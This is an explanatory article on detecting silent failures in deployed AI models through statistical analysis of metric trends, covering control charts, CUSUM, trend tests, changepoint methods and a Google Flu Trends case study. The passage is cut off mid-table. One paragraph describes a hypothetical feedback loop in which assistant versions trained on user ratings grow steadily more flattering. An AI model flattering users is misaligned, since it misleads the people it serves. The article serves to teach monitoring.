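# Diagnosing silent failures in deployed AI models from the shape and spread of metric changes

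## Silent failures and the explanations a rising metric can have

A deployed model is a machine-learning model that an organisation has put into service, for example to rank search results, score loan applications or answer users' questions. It is one part of a system in which pipelines prepare its inputs, servers carry its outputs, an application presents them, and people or other software act on them. A fault in any part can make the whole system perform worse, and so can a change in the world since the model's training data was collected.

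In a silent failure, a deployed system does its job worse while no error, alarm or routine metric marks the decline as a failure. Most software failures produce an error that a monitoring tool counts, such as a server crash or a request timeout. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that fail "not with crashes, but through wrong decisions". A model can fail this way while its answers keep arriving on time and in the right format.

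Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, describe a silent failure they found while stress-testing a gateway, software that passes requests to several companies' language models. When two processes handled the same conversation at once, each read the history, added a turn and wrote the history back, and the second write erased the first. The model then answered without the lost turns, but every request still returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed the problem only because a separate benchmark of conversational consistency showed drops they could not explain.

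A silent failure often appears as a metric that rises too slowly to set off an alarm, and working back from that metric to the cause is hard. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that isolating the root cause was the most common challenge, appearing in 31 of them. The tools in this literature automate detection far more than diagnosis. There is also little evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate one in live production.

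### What operators measure in place of the truth

A metric series is one measured quantity, such as the share of bad answers, recorded at regular intervals. Operators usually also compute it for categories, which are subsets of the traffic such as one topic, language, platform or model version. They do this because failures often occur in a small part of the inputs and don't show in the overall figure, as *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) points out. For example, if the share of bad answers rises from 1% to 2% in a language that makes up 2% of the traffic, the overall rate rises by 0.02 percentage points.

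The best way to identify a model's bad answers is to check them against the true labels, the outcomes that show whether the model was right, but these often come late or not at all. In payment fraud, operators commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026). *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives the example of a bank that learns whether the applicants it accepted repay, but never learns whether the rejected ones would have. The system's own output can also change the label. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) raises this problem for clinical AI, where a recommendation may change the patient's outcome. A correct warning that leads to treatment can then look like a false alarm because the patient stayed well.

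An assistant's open-ended answers may have no true label to wait for. Pandey (2026) makes this point about AI agents' long, multi-step tasks in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*. Operators therefore use a judge, a classifier or language model that scores or labels outputs for the metric. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes how Pinterest samples content on its platform, has a language model label it, and computes a daily estimate of how much breaks its policies, with breakdowns. Such an estimate can change because the content changed or because the judge did.

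### How often failures are silent

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines a measurement as blind to a class of failures if, while the system is failing in that way, the measurement returns a value indistinguishable from its healthy values and no other signal flags the discrepancy. The paper calls the blindness structural when nothing computed from the available signals could reveal the failure, and incidental when a suitable measurement exists in principle but nobody has deployed it. A rate that rises slowly within its alarm limits fits the incidental kind, because the series shows the rise but the alarm only compares each new value with a fixed limit.

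Bajaj then collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, company post-mortems and the technology press, and classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and the failure was discovered through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint. That figure excludes a further 14 synthetic incidents, which Bajaj composed from anonymised company experience.

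The 53% describes 36 incidents and is a poor estimate for any wider set. Five of the 19 silent failures are failures of evaluation itself, which are silent by Bajaj's definition; without them the count is 14 of 31, or 45%. One incident involved the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which was not an AI system. Bajaj assigned all the labels. A second annotator agreed on the class of failure (infrastructure, safety and so on) for all 20 incidents in a subsample, but did not check the label "silent". Bajaj discloses that this annotator also wrote *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, which Bajaj cites.

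Selection matters more than any of this. Public records favour severe incidents, as Bajaj acknowledges, and a failure that an alarm caught within the hour seldom ends up in court, which would raise the recorded share of silent failures. Silent failures that nobody ever discovered are missing from the records, which would lower it.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal incident database from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents, against 13.7% for other cloud services. These figures may include ordinary outages that customers reported before monitors detected them, so they don't measure how many failures were silent. Nearly half of the generative-AI services were also still in development or preview, and many of their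 monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Still, like Bajaj's cases, the gap suggests that monitoring built for ordinary software misses more when the product is a model's output.

### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant. Every week the company samples 10,000 conversations at random, and a language-model judge flags those in which the assistant's answers fall short of a written standard. The judge flags 140 conversations (1.4%) at the start and 222 (2.22%) after 26 weeks, a rise of 0.82 percentage points, or 59% relative to the starting rate. Servers are healthy, response times are normal, and no weekly figure has crossed the alarm limit. Each sampled conversation is labeled with its topic, language, platform and model version, so the company can also compute the rate for any of these categories.

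Has the assistant got worse? There are six rival explanations for the climb.

The rise could be noise. A random sample never matches the whole exactly, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin seldom give exactly 50 heads. Flagged conversations can go from 150 one week to 130 the next when nothing has changed. Naveed and colleagues list telling real drift from noise, seasonal variation and batch effects as one of the standing problems of monitoring. A statistical test can estimate how large and how steady a rise could be by chance.

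External drift is a change in the users, the inputs or the world that the system did not cause. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that tax requests to its assistant Claude were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. An assistant that is weak on tax would perform worse overall in April even if the assistant itself had not changed.

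Drift takes two forms. Let x be the input and y the right answer. In an input shift, such as the April rush, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes but the right answer to each input, P(y | x), stays the same. This raises the flagged rate only if the assistant handles the new inputs worse. In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. If a legislature abolishes a deduction, for example, the assistant's old answer about it becomes wrong even though users ask the same question. A concept shift can therefore make an unchanged model worse on familiar questions, and a judge without information about the new law may not flag the wrong answers.

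A change in the traffic mix can also change an overall metric. Say the judge flags 1% of coding conversations and 3% of medical ones. If medical questions become a larger share of traffic, the overall rate rises even though neither category's rate has changed. Anthropic (2026) recorded a change of this kind in its March Economic Index report. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use of Claude.ai rose from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average value of a task, measured by the US hourly wage for such work, fell from $49.3 to $47.9, mostly because simple factual questions increased and coding decreased.

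Events outside the company often cause a change in mix, so it overlaps with external drift. Part of the fall in coursework, for example, came from students being on winter break. But a company can also change its own mix. Coding was moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's interface for developers, so the average on Claude.ai would have fallen even if the same people had kept doing the same work. Mix can also vary within a week. According to the June report, personal use makes up about 35% of the use of chat and Anthropic's Cowork product on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so a daily series would show a swing that a weekly series would not.

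The cause may also be the system itself. The company may have released a new model version, edited the instructions that the assistant receives before each conversation, or introduced a bug. For instance, a release that shortens the assistant's memory of a conversation would produce more answers that ignore what the user said earlier. Many such faults would make the metric jump suddenly, but the bug that Pandey and Singh found could make it rise gradually. The bug erased turns only when two processes collided, so on a service with growing traffic, the collisions and the bad answers could increase week by week even though the faulty code had been there from the start.

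The judge may have changed while the assistant stayed the same. A language-model judge usually runs on another company's servers, and Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, notes that after a silent version update or an edit to the scoring prompt, every alarm could mean either a worse product or a different judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports an experiment in which two adjacent versions of the model Mistral-Small scored the same set of proposals. Switching to the newer version changed 59% of the top-scoring 30%, and the newer version gave 93% of all the proposals the same score.

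Human reviewers' judgments can also shift. When the measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on Facebook and Instagram, Meta attributed the increase largely to better reviewer training and new review workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples. Social Media Today remarked that this made it hard to tell whether the rise was significant. A change in counting rules can also raise a metric. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, a public log of changes in method, attributes a rise in fake-account removals between the first and second quarters of 2023 to a change in accounting. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company's next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, so prevalence figures from before and after that change will come from different methods.

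The last possible explanation is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, labels or training data. Suppose users tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, and the company trains each new version of the assistant on those ratings. The next version flatters users a little more and gets more approval for it, which trains the following version to flatter them too. If the judge counts flattery as a fault, the flagged rate rises from version to version without any bug. Whether the loop grows or dies away depends on how much of the excess flattery carries over from each version to the next.

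### Why more than one can be true

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A marketing campaign could bring in users with harder questions in the same month that the company updates its judge, and the 0.82 points would then come partly from the changed mix of questions and partly from the changed measurement. One cause can also set off another. For example, a new group of users may rate answers by its own tastes, and if those ratings enter the training data, external drift starts a feedback loop. It therefore makes more sense for the company to ask how much of the rise each explanation accounts for than to look for a single cause.

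Causes can also cancel each other out. If the judge becomes more lenient while the assistant gets worse, the flagged rate may stay at 1.4% for the whole half-year. Because different combinations of causes can produce the same trend, a flat rate is weak evidence that the assistant is still working well, just as a rising rate is weak evidence that it is getting worse.

The two figures nearly rule out noise as the whole explanation. In samples of 10,000, chance typically moves a count of this size by 10 to 15 conversations either way, and the rise from 140 to 222 is far larger than that. Chance may still account for a small part of it. The other five explanations remain possible. The rate could have risen from 1.4% to 2.22% by a few conversations a week, or stayed flat for months and then jumped on the day of a release. The rise could have occurred in every topic and language, or in one topic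 big enough to raise the total. Weekly figures for the whole half-year, broken down by category, can distinguish some of these histories, which the two figures cannot.

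## Telling a steady trend from noise

Suppose the company plots all 26 weekly figures and finds that the flagged rate climbed from 1.4% to 2.22% at a roughly even pace, about 0.033 percentage points a week. To judge the climb, it first has to know how much a weekly figure usually varies by chance alone.

### Sampling error for a rate

If the true rate is p and the company samples n conversations independently, the sampled rate has a standard error, roughly its typical distance from p, of

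√(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of samples fall within two standard errors of the true rate. Halfway through the climb, p is 1.81%, so with 10,000 conversations the standard error is √(0.0181 × 0.9819 / 10,000) = 0.00133, or 0.13 percentage points. That is four times the weekly rise, so no week stands out from its neighbours, and the later of two adjacent weeks will have the lower figure about 43% of the time.

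The 26 weeks together give much more information. The company can fit a straight line to them by least squares, which minimizes the total squared distance between the line and the points. The standard error of the slope is the weekly standard error divided by √Σ(t − t̄)², where t is the week number and t̄ its average. For 26 weeks the sum is 1,462.5 and its square root is 38.2, so the slope has a standard error of 0.133 / 38.2 = 0.0035 points a week. The fitted slope of 0.033 is between nine and ten standard errors from zero. If the assumptions behind the formula hold, chance would almost never produce such a slope.

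The slope doesn't show that the rise was gradual. If the rate had stayed at 1.4% for 13 weeks, then jumped to 2.22% and stayed there, the fitted line would be even steeper, at about 0.047 points a week. Finding when and how the rate changed requires other methods.

### Control charts, run rules and the CUSUM

The slope is calculated at the end of the half-year. Control charts track a metric as each value arrives, and factories have used them since Walter Shewhart introduced them in 1924. A control chart has a centre line at the metric's normal level and limits three standard errors above and below it. At a normal rate of 1.4%, the standard error is 0.117 percentage points, so the limits are 1.05% and 1.75%. A healthy process crosses these limits about once in 370 data points, according to *Shewhart control chart rules*, a guide by the software vendor Analyse-it.

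The chart catches sudden jumps well. If the rate had gone from 1.4% to 2.22% overnight, the next weekly figure would almost certainly have crossed the limit. The chart is slower to catch a gradual climb, but in this case an alarm by week 9 was still slightly more likely than not. The company got no alarm because it had picked a fixed limit of, say, 2.5% without working out the sampling error. A chart that keeps recalculating its centre line can also miss a climb. If the centre is the average of the previous eight weeks, it rises along with the metric, and each new figure is on average only 0.15 percentage points above it.

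Run rules make a control chart more sensitive to small shifts by checking several points at once. A common rule raises an alarm when nine points in a row fall on the same side of the centre line. The chance of this happening in any given nine points from a healthy process is 1 in 256. Each added rule also brings more false alarms, and Analyse-it puts the rate for one set of four rules at one in about 92 points. Even so, *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a chapter on statistical process control in health care, finds that combining two run rules with the three-standard-error limits balances false alarms and missed changes well for charts of 20 to 30 points, which is about half a year of weekly data.

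The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses the sizes of the deviations as well as their direction. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the recursion for an upward shift:

C₀ = 0, Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (Xₙ − μ₀) − k).

Here Xₙ is the new value, μ₀ the normal level and k an allowance, usually half the shift the operator wants to detect. Subtracting the allowance makes the sum Cₙ tend to fall while the process is healthy, and taking the maximum with zero keeps it from going negative. An alarm sounds when Cₙ exceeds a limit h.

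In the example it is easiest to work with counts. The normal count is 140 with a standard error of about 12, so a company that wants to catch a shift of one standard error sets k at 6 and subtracts 146 from each week's count. It sets h at five standard errors, or 59. With invented counts that follow the climb, the first eight weeks give:

| Week | Flagged | Flagged − 146 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
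| 1 | 140 | −6 | 0 |
| 2 | 151 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 138 | −8 | 0 |
| 4 | 157 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 149 | 3 | 14 |
| 6 | 166 | 20 | 34 |
| 7 | 158 | 12 | 46 |
| 8 | 171 | 25 | 71 |

The CUSUM passes 59 in week 8, although no weekly count has reached the control chart's limit of 175. The nine-in-a-row rule could not fire before week 12 because the count in week 3 was below 140.

The CUSUM has little advantage over a well-set control chart on a climb this fast. Its advantage is much larger when a shift is small and stays small. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares the average number of points each method needs to detect a lasting shift. For a shift of half a standard error, the control chart needs 155 points and the CUSUM 38. For one standard error, they need 44 and 10. For three standard errors, the control chart is slightly faster, at 2.0 points against 2.6. Because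 each method is faster for some shift sizes, operators often run both.

### A trend test

The Mann-Kendall test checks whether a series tends to rise or fall over its whole length. Its statistic, S, is the number of pairs of points in which the later value is higher minus the number in which it is lower. Without a trend, S averages zero and has variance n(n − 1)(2n + 5) / 18 for n points without ties. *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a page from the US national laboratory PNNL, explains that the trend may be curved and the errors need not be normally distributed.

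The eight counts in the table form 28 pairs. The later count is higher in 23 of them and lower in 5, so S, the difference, is 18. That is about two standard deviations from zero, which is weak evidence of a trend. All 26 weeks form 325 pairs, and a climb like the company's would typically give about 280 rising and 45 falling. S would then be about 235, or about five standard deviations from zero. The test works well for a slow climb, but like the fitted line it also responds to a single jump.

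### What breaks the calculation

All these methods need an estimate of how much the metric varies when nothing is wrong, and the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) often gives too low a figure. It assumes that every conversation is an independent draw at the same underlying rate, but that rate also varies between weeks, for example because of a holiday or a prompt that many users copy from each other. If it varies with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the weekly standard error becomes √(0.13² + 0.2²) = 0.24 points, and the slope is about five standard errors from zero instead of nine. Sampling several conversations from the same user also makes the formula's figure too low, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. The company can check for extra variation by measuring how far the weekly figures scatter around the fitted line. If the scatter is well above 0.13 points, the company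 should use it instead of the formula.

Autocorrelation is a bigger problem. Errors are autocorrelated when high errors tend to follow high ones and low errors tend to follow low ones, so neighbouring weeks partly repeat the same information. In *Data Analysis Toolkit #11*, Kirchner (1996) simulated series of 100 points with no trend and tested each for a slope at the 5% level. The test found a trend in about 30% of them when the autocorrelation was 0.5, and in more than half when it was 0.9. A longer series doesn't reduce these false positives. Autocorrelation also makes control methods give more false alarms. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to give a false alarm every 200 points gives one every 38 when the autocorrelation is 0.5.

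In a long series, an autocorrelation of ρ multiplies the standard error of the slope by roughly √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). This factor is 1.7 for ρ = 0.5 and 3 for ρ = 0.8, so the company's slope would be about 5.4 or 3.1 standard errors from zero. Here ρ is the autocorrelation of the errors left after fitting the line, since a trend alone makes a series autocorrelated. It is hard to estimate from 26 points, and Kirchner warns that the usual estimate tends to be too low. An analyst who knows the source of the autocorrelation should add it to the model as a variable. Otherwise, they can keep only widely spaced points, average over longer periods, or fit a model that includes the autocorrelation.

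In a short series, a seasonal cycle can look like a trend. If a rate peaks every July, data from January to July will show a rise that can't be distinguished from a lasting one. Statisticians account for seasons by adding a yearly wave to the fitted line or by comparing each month only with the same month in other years. Hirsch and Slack (1984), in *A nonparametric trend test for seasonal data with serial dependence*, built a test of the second type and found that it remained reliable under autocorrelation unless the autocorrelation was strong or the record was only about five years long, and few deployed models have metrics that go back even that far.

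Sometimes the operator creates the autocorrelation by averaging the data. Dashboards often show a moving average, and neighbouring values of a four-week moving average share three of their four weeks. Averaging therefore gives pure noise an autocorrelation of 0.75 from one week to the next, and the noise drifts in long, smooth waves. The company should run its tests on the raw weekly counts instead.

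### Looking every week

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time if the company runs it once, on a date chosen in advance. Monitoring repeats the test, and with 26 independent weekly tests the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or 74%. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) simulated this effect with six equally good language models answering 2,000 questions. When the researchers checked the results once, two standard ranking methods wrongly found differences between the models in 3.3% and 3.6% of runs. When they checked 200 times, the standard methods erred in 30% to 51% of runs, while a test designed for repeated checks erred in 1.6%.

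Such tests are called anytime-valid because their error rate holds no matter how often the operator looks or when they stop. One type is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with, say, 95% probability. An ordinary 95% interval has that probability only for a single look.

Another type of monitor works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The company starts with a stake of 1. Each week it multiplies the stake by the probability of that week's count at a true rate of 1.55%, divided by the count's probability at 1.4%. While the rate is still 1.4%, the bet is fair, so the stake's expected value stays at 1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α to at most α. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cites this inequality as the basis for such monitors. For α = 5%, the company raises the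 alarm when the stake reaches 20. With the eight counts in the table, the stake falls to 0.26 by week 3, climbs to 17 in week 7 and reaches 194 in week 8, when the CUSUM also alarms.

The bet did well here because the climb began in week 1. If the climb had followed 26 healthy weeks with counts of 140, the stake would already have shrunk to about one four-hundred-millionth of its starting value, and winning that back would have delayed the alarm. A CUSUM avoids this by resetting to zero, but it will eventually raise a false alarm on a healthy process. A company can reduce the delay and keep the guarantee against false alarms by splitting its stake among several possible start dates.

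*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library that combines a few human labels with many labels from a judge. To correct the judge's bias, GLIDE adds the average gap between the human and judge labels to the judge's overall rate. It then tracks the corrected rate with a confidence sequence.

GLIDE's tutorial *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates 50 weeks of an assistant whose hallucination rate stays at 28%, below an alarm threshold of 30%. Computing a new confidence interval each week gives four false alarms, while the anytime-valid monitor gives none. In a second simulation, the rate starts to climb after week 15. The weekly intervals first raise an alarm in week 10, before the rate has changed. The monitor raises one in week 38, when the true rate is about 55%, some 20 weeks after it passed the threshold.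 The monitor is this slow partly because it has only 20 human labels a week and partly because it tracks the average over all weeks so far, which the early healthy weeks lower. The tutorial also allows the monitor a 30% chance of ever giving a false alarm, and a stricter setting would make it even slower.

Using labels more efficiently can shorten the delay. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) monitored a model that predicts forest types and detected excess risk much sooner when it added predicted errors to the occasional true labels. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies anytime-valid monitoring to credit models and tests whether they still separate risky borrowers from safe ones as well as their scores imply. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* recommends these methods for risk systems but uses simple thresholds in its own evaluation.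 A guarantee that holds under repeated looks doesn't cover the other problems. If the healthy rate varies from week to week, the bet in the example is no longer fair, and false alarms can exceed 5%.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends shows how much autocorrelation can matter in a real series. Google launched the service in 2008 to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness from how often people searched for certain terms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the same share later from doctors' reports, so anyone could check the estimates.

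The worst error came in the week of 13 January 2013, when Google estimated 10.56% and the CDC reported 4.52%. These figures are from *Google Disease Trends*, Google's own account of the failure, by Copeland, Romano and colleagues. But the problem began before that winter. In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues report that Google's estimate was above the CDC's in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. The errors were also autocorrelated, so one week's error helped to predict the next week's.

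A sign test shows how unlikely 100 high weeks out of 108 would be by chance. If each week's estimate were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the weeks were independent, the expected number of high weeks would be 54, with a standard deviation of √108 / 2 ≈ 5.2. The actual number is 46 above the expected 54, so z = 46 / 5.2 ≈ 8.9.

However, the weeks were not independent. If the autocorrelation between the signs of neighbouring weeks were 0.8, for example, the 108 weeks would carry about as much information as 108 × (1 − 0.8)/(1 + 0.8) = 12 independent ones. The share of high weeks would still be 93%, but its standard error would rise to 0.5/√12 = 0.14, and z would fall to about 3. That would still be fairly strong evidence that the estimates were biased upwards, but far weaker than in the first calculation.

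The cause of the bias is disputed. Copeland and colleagues blamed heavy news coverage of the 2012–13 flu season, which they said led people who weren't ill to search for flu. Google's detector removed sudden spikes in searches, because spikes caused by news usually lasted three to seven days. It missed a surge that lasted a whole season, much as a control chart with a moving centre line misses a slow climb. *Performance of eHealth Data Sources in Local Influenza Surveillance* provides independent evidence that news can have this effect. In spring 2009, Google's estimates rose sharply when local media reports peaked, while actual flu cases and calls to a nurses' helpline showed no such peak.

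Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause. They think it unlikely that there was more coverage in 2012–13 than during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 or the swine flu pandemic of 2009, when the model did relatively well. The errors were also large before the coverage began. In the first week of 2012, Google's estimate was about 65% above the CDC's. There was little flu at the time, so in percentage points, the measure Google had used, this error was only about a fifth of the error a year later.

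Their own explanation is that Google changed its search service. In June 2011 Google started suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 it started showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms. Both changes could have increased flu-related searches without any increase in flu. The timing of these changes fits the errors of 2011–12 better than the timing of the news does. Google's errors also rose and fell with searches for flu treatments and for the difference between flu and a cold. But this evidence is a correlation, and outsiders didn't know which terms the model used.

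In 2013 Google changed the model to dampen surges linked to news, and the new estimates were about 12% lower in the weeks where the two versions overlap. Dampening would lower the estimates whatever had raised them, so the drop is poor evidence that news was the cause. The updated model's estimates were still too high in 23 of its first 31 weeks. If the weekly errors are independent, that gives z = 2.7, but if they have an autocorrelation of 0.8, z is only 0.9, so those weeks alone can't show whether the bias remained. The errors were still autocorrelated nationally and in nine of ten US regions.

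*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) partly defends the service. The CDC's first figures were also incomplete and changed as late reports came in, so health officials had no perfect alternative at the time. Measured against those first figures, Google's errors look smaller than critics had reported, although 2012–13 remains extreme. Kandula and Shaman also used recent CDC figures and Google's recent estimates to correct each new estimate, which reduced the squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13. Google could have made much of this correction without knowing why its estimates were wrong.

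Long runs of errors in the same direction are strong evidence against independent noise, but they don't identify the cause. A season of alarming news, a lasting change to the search page and a badly calibrated model can each keep the estimates too high for months. The weekly counts for each search term would have helped separate these explanations, but Google kept its terms secret. When a newspaper printed one of them in 2008, searches for it rose immediately.

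## Finding when a change began and what shape it has

The company now has good evidence that its flagged rate rose, but either a steady climb or a single jump in week 14 would have passed the tests. If the rate jumped, engineers can check the company's release log to see what they changed that week, but if it climbed evenly from the start, no single entry stands out.

A changepoint is a time when the level, slope or spread of a series changes. In a step, the level changes once and then holds. In a ramp, the change builds steadily over many intervals. Most methods for dating changepoints are designed to detect steps, and they can give misleading dates when the change is a ramp.

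### Weighing fit against the number of changes

Offline methods work on a finished series. They cut it into segments, fit a constant level to each, and search for the cuts with the lowest total cost. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011), in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*, write this cost as

C(segment 1) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm,

where m is the number of changepoints, C measures how badly a constant level fits a segment, and β is the penalty for each changepoint. For roughly normal noise, C is the sum of squared distances from the segment's average, divided by the noise variance. Without a penalty, the best solution would put a cut between every two points, which fits perfectly and explains nothing. A common penalty charges log n (the natural logarithm of the number of points) for each parameter. A step adds two parameters, its date and its new level,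 so β = 2 log n.

There are 2²⁵ ways to cut up 26 weeks, or about 34 million, but a program doesn't need to try them all. Let F(s) be the lowest cost for the first s points. The best solution has some last changepoint t, and the points up to t must themselves have the best possible cuts. So

F(s) = min over t < s of [F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) + β], with F(0) = −β.

Solving this for s = 1, 2, and so on up to 26 takes only 351 comparisons, but the number grows with the square of the length, so the search is slow for very long series. Killick and colleagues' method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), speeds up the search by discarding candidates. If F(t) + C(points t + 1 to s) is already at least F(s), PELT drops t as a candidate for the last changepoint, because a cut at s will do at least as well whatever data come later. PELT finds the same answer as the full search, and if changepoints keep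 occurring as the series gets longer, its running time grows only in proportion to the length.

### A step and a ramp fitted to the same counts

Suppose the company adds up its flagged conversations by fortnight. The first four totals come from the eight weekly counts given earlier, and the other nine are also invented to follow the climb:

291, 295, 315, 329, 318, 371, 349, 392, 369, 411, 428, 403, 447.

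Each total comes from 20,000 conversations and has a noise variance of about 355. The company can compare a step with a ramp using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) gives the BIC as −2 log L + k log n, where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. When the noise variance is known, the first term is the squared error divided by that variance, plus a constant that is the same for every model. With 13 points, each parameter adds log 13, or 2.565, to the score.

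| Model | Squared error | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 31,615 | 1 | 91.6 |
| One step, after fortnight 5 | 8,513 | 3 | 31.7 |
| Two steps, after fortnights 5 and 9 | 3,105 | 5 | 21.6 |
| Straight line | 2,625 | 2 | 12.5 |

The straight line scores best because it has the smallest error and needs only two parameters. Its 9-point lead over the two-step model corresponds very roughly to odds of 90 to 1 in its favor, if both models were equally plausible beforehand.

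A program that fits only constant levels would not try the line. It would choose two steps, since a third raises the score to 24.1, and would report that the rate jumped from 1.55% to 1.85% in week 11 and to 2.11% in week 19, though neither jump happened. Engineers who searched the release log for those weeks might well find a release in each and blame it.

Eight weeks of data were too few to tell whether the change was a ramp or a step. On the weekly counts, a straight line has a squared error of 303 and the best step has 336, a negligible difference when the variance of a single count is about 140. If a ramp rises by R in total, the best single step leaves an extra squared error of about R²/48 per point. A longer record of a metric climbing at the same rate has both more points and a larger R, so the evidence grows with the cube of the record's length, and doubling the number of weeks gives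 eight times as much.

The same error occurs with real data. *Detecting changes in slope with an L0 penalty* (Maidstone, Fearnhead and Letchford, 2017) analysed the angle of a rotating bacterium, which alternates between resting and turning at a roughly constant speed. A model with constant levels fitted each turn as several short rests. In simulations in *Inference for Multiple Change-points in Piecewise Locally Stationary Time Series* (2026), a method that assumes stable segments likewise reported many separate breaks where the change was smooth. *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series* (2025) argues that constant levels are often unrealistic because an average can drift smoothly between jumps.

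Piecewise-linear models avoid the false steps. Maidstone and colleagues' method, CPOP, fits straight lines joined end to end and adds a penalty each time the slope changes. On 11,912 measurements of the bacterium, joined lines fitted better than constant levels for any given number of parameters.

Two shortcuts for finding changes in slope work poorly, as Fearnhead and Grose (2022) explain in *cpop*. The first is to subtract each value from the next, which turns a change in slope into a change in level. In the company's series, these differences would average 3.3 conversations, each with a standard error of about 19, so the climb would almost disappear in the noise. The second is binary segmentation, which finds one changepoint, splits the series there and repeats the search on each part. When the slope changes more than once, this method often places the first changepoint midway between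 two real ones and can't correct the mistake later.

A model made only of joined lines has the opposite weakness of representing a sudden step as a short, steep ramp, so it makes sense to fit both kinds of model. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that monitors about 800,000 series for small losses of performance, with separate detectors for sudden and gradual changes. The detector for sudden changes relies partly on the CUSUM. The detector for gradual changes removes seasonal patterns and checks whether a straight line fits the remaining trend. If it does, the system dates the change to the start of the trend. Otherwise, it looks for the split that leaves the least variance on both sides.

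Autocorrelated noise can create false changes in slope as well as false trends. Grantham and colleagues discuss the claim that global warming has sped up again since the 1970s. A simple fit gives a warming rate of about 0.015°C a year before 2015 and 0.021°C after. But this second acceleration is no longer significant once the analysis accounts for the noise's autocorrelation of about 0.53. The acceleration would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. For autocorrelated noise, Fearnhead and Grose recommend using a penalty above 2 log n and comparing the changepoints found with a range of penalties.

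### Detecting a change as the data arrive

Online methods update their answer with each new value. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last changepoint. Their algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates the probabilities in three steps:

1. It moves a fraction H of the total probability to run length zero and makes every other run one interval longer. H, the hazard rate, is the chance of a changepoint at each interval. If changes come every 50 weeks on average, H is 1/50.
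2. It multiplies each run length's probability by the likelihood of the new value under that run. A long run predicts the value from all its past values, while a new run has only a broad initial guess.
3. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the company's count has been close to 140 for a long time, and then two counts in a row are 175 and 178. Suppose also that H is 1/50 and that a new run's first count is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 500. After the first high count, the probability that a new run has begun is only about 9%, because changes are rare and a single outlier is possible. After the second, it is about 92%, and nearly all of that probability is for a run that began with the first high count.

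This algorithm also assumes that values within a run come from one fixed distribution. On a ramp, each run's prediction gradually falls behind the data, so the algorithm may start new runs repeatedly.

None of these methods gives a reliable date automatically. Costa, Tucci and colleagues (2026) tested 12 of them, including PELT and the Bayesian method, in *Evaluating Change Point Detection Methods for Software Performance Regression Analysis*. They used software speed measurements in which experts had marked suspected changes, and scored each method by F1, which combines the share of its reported changes that match the experts' with the share of the experts' changes that it found. The average F1 was 0.70 with default settings and 0.90 when the researchers used the experts' answers to choose the best settings for each series, which an operator can't do. The simple binary segmentation method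 did best overall, although unlike PELT it may miss the set of changes that minimizes its objective function.

The experts also disagreed with each other. Of the 5,815 distinct changepoints that at least one expert marked, only 618 were marked by all five who examined the series. Costa and colleagues left out series with fewer than 50 points and cite earlier findings that the methods do poorly below 30. The company has only 26 weekly points, so it should treat an automatically detected date as a lead to follow up.

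### What different shapes can mean

Even a correctly identified shape leaves several possible causes:

| Shape | Causes that can produce it |
|---|---|
| Step | A release to all users at once; a new version of the judge; a change in counting rules |
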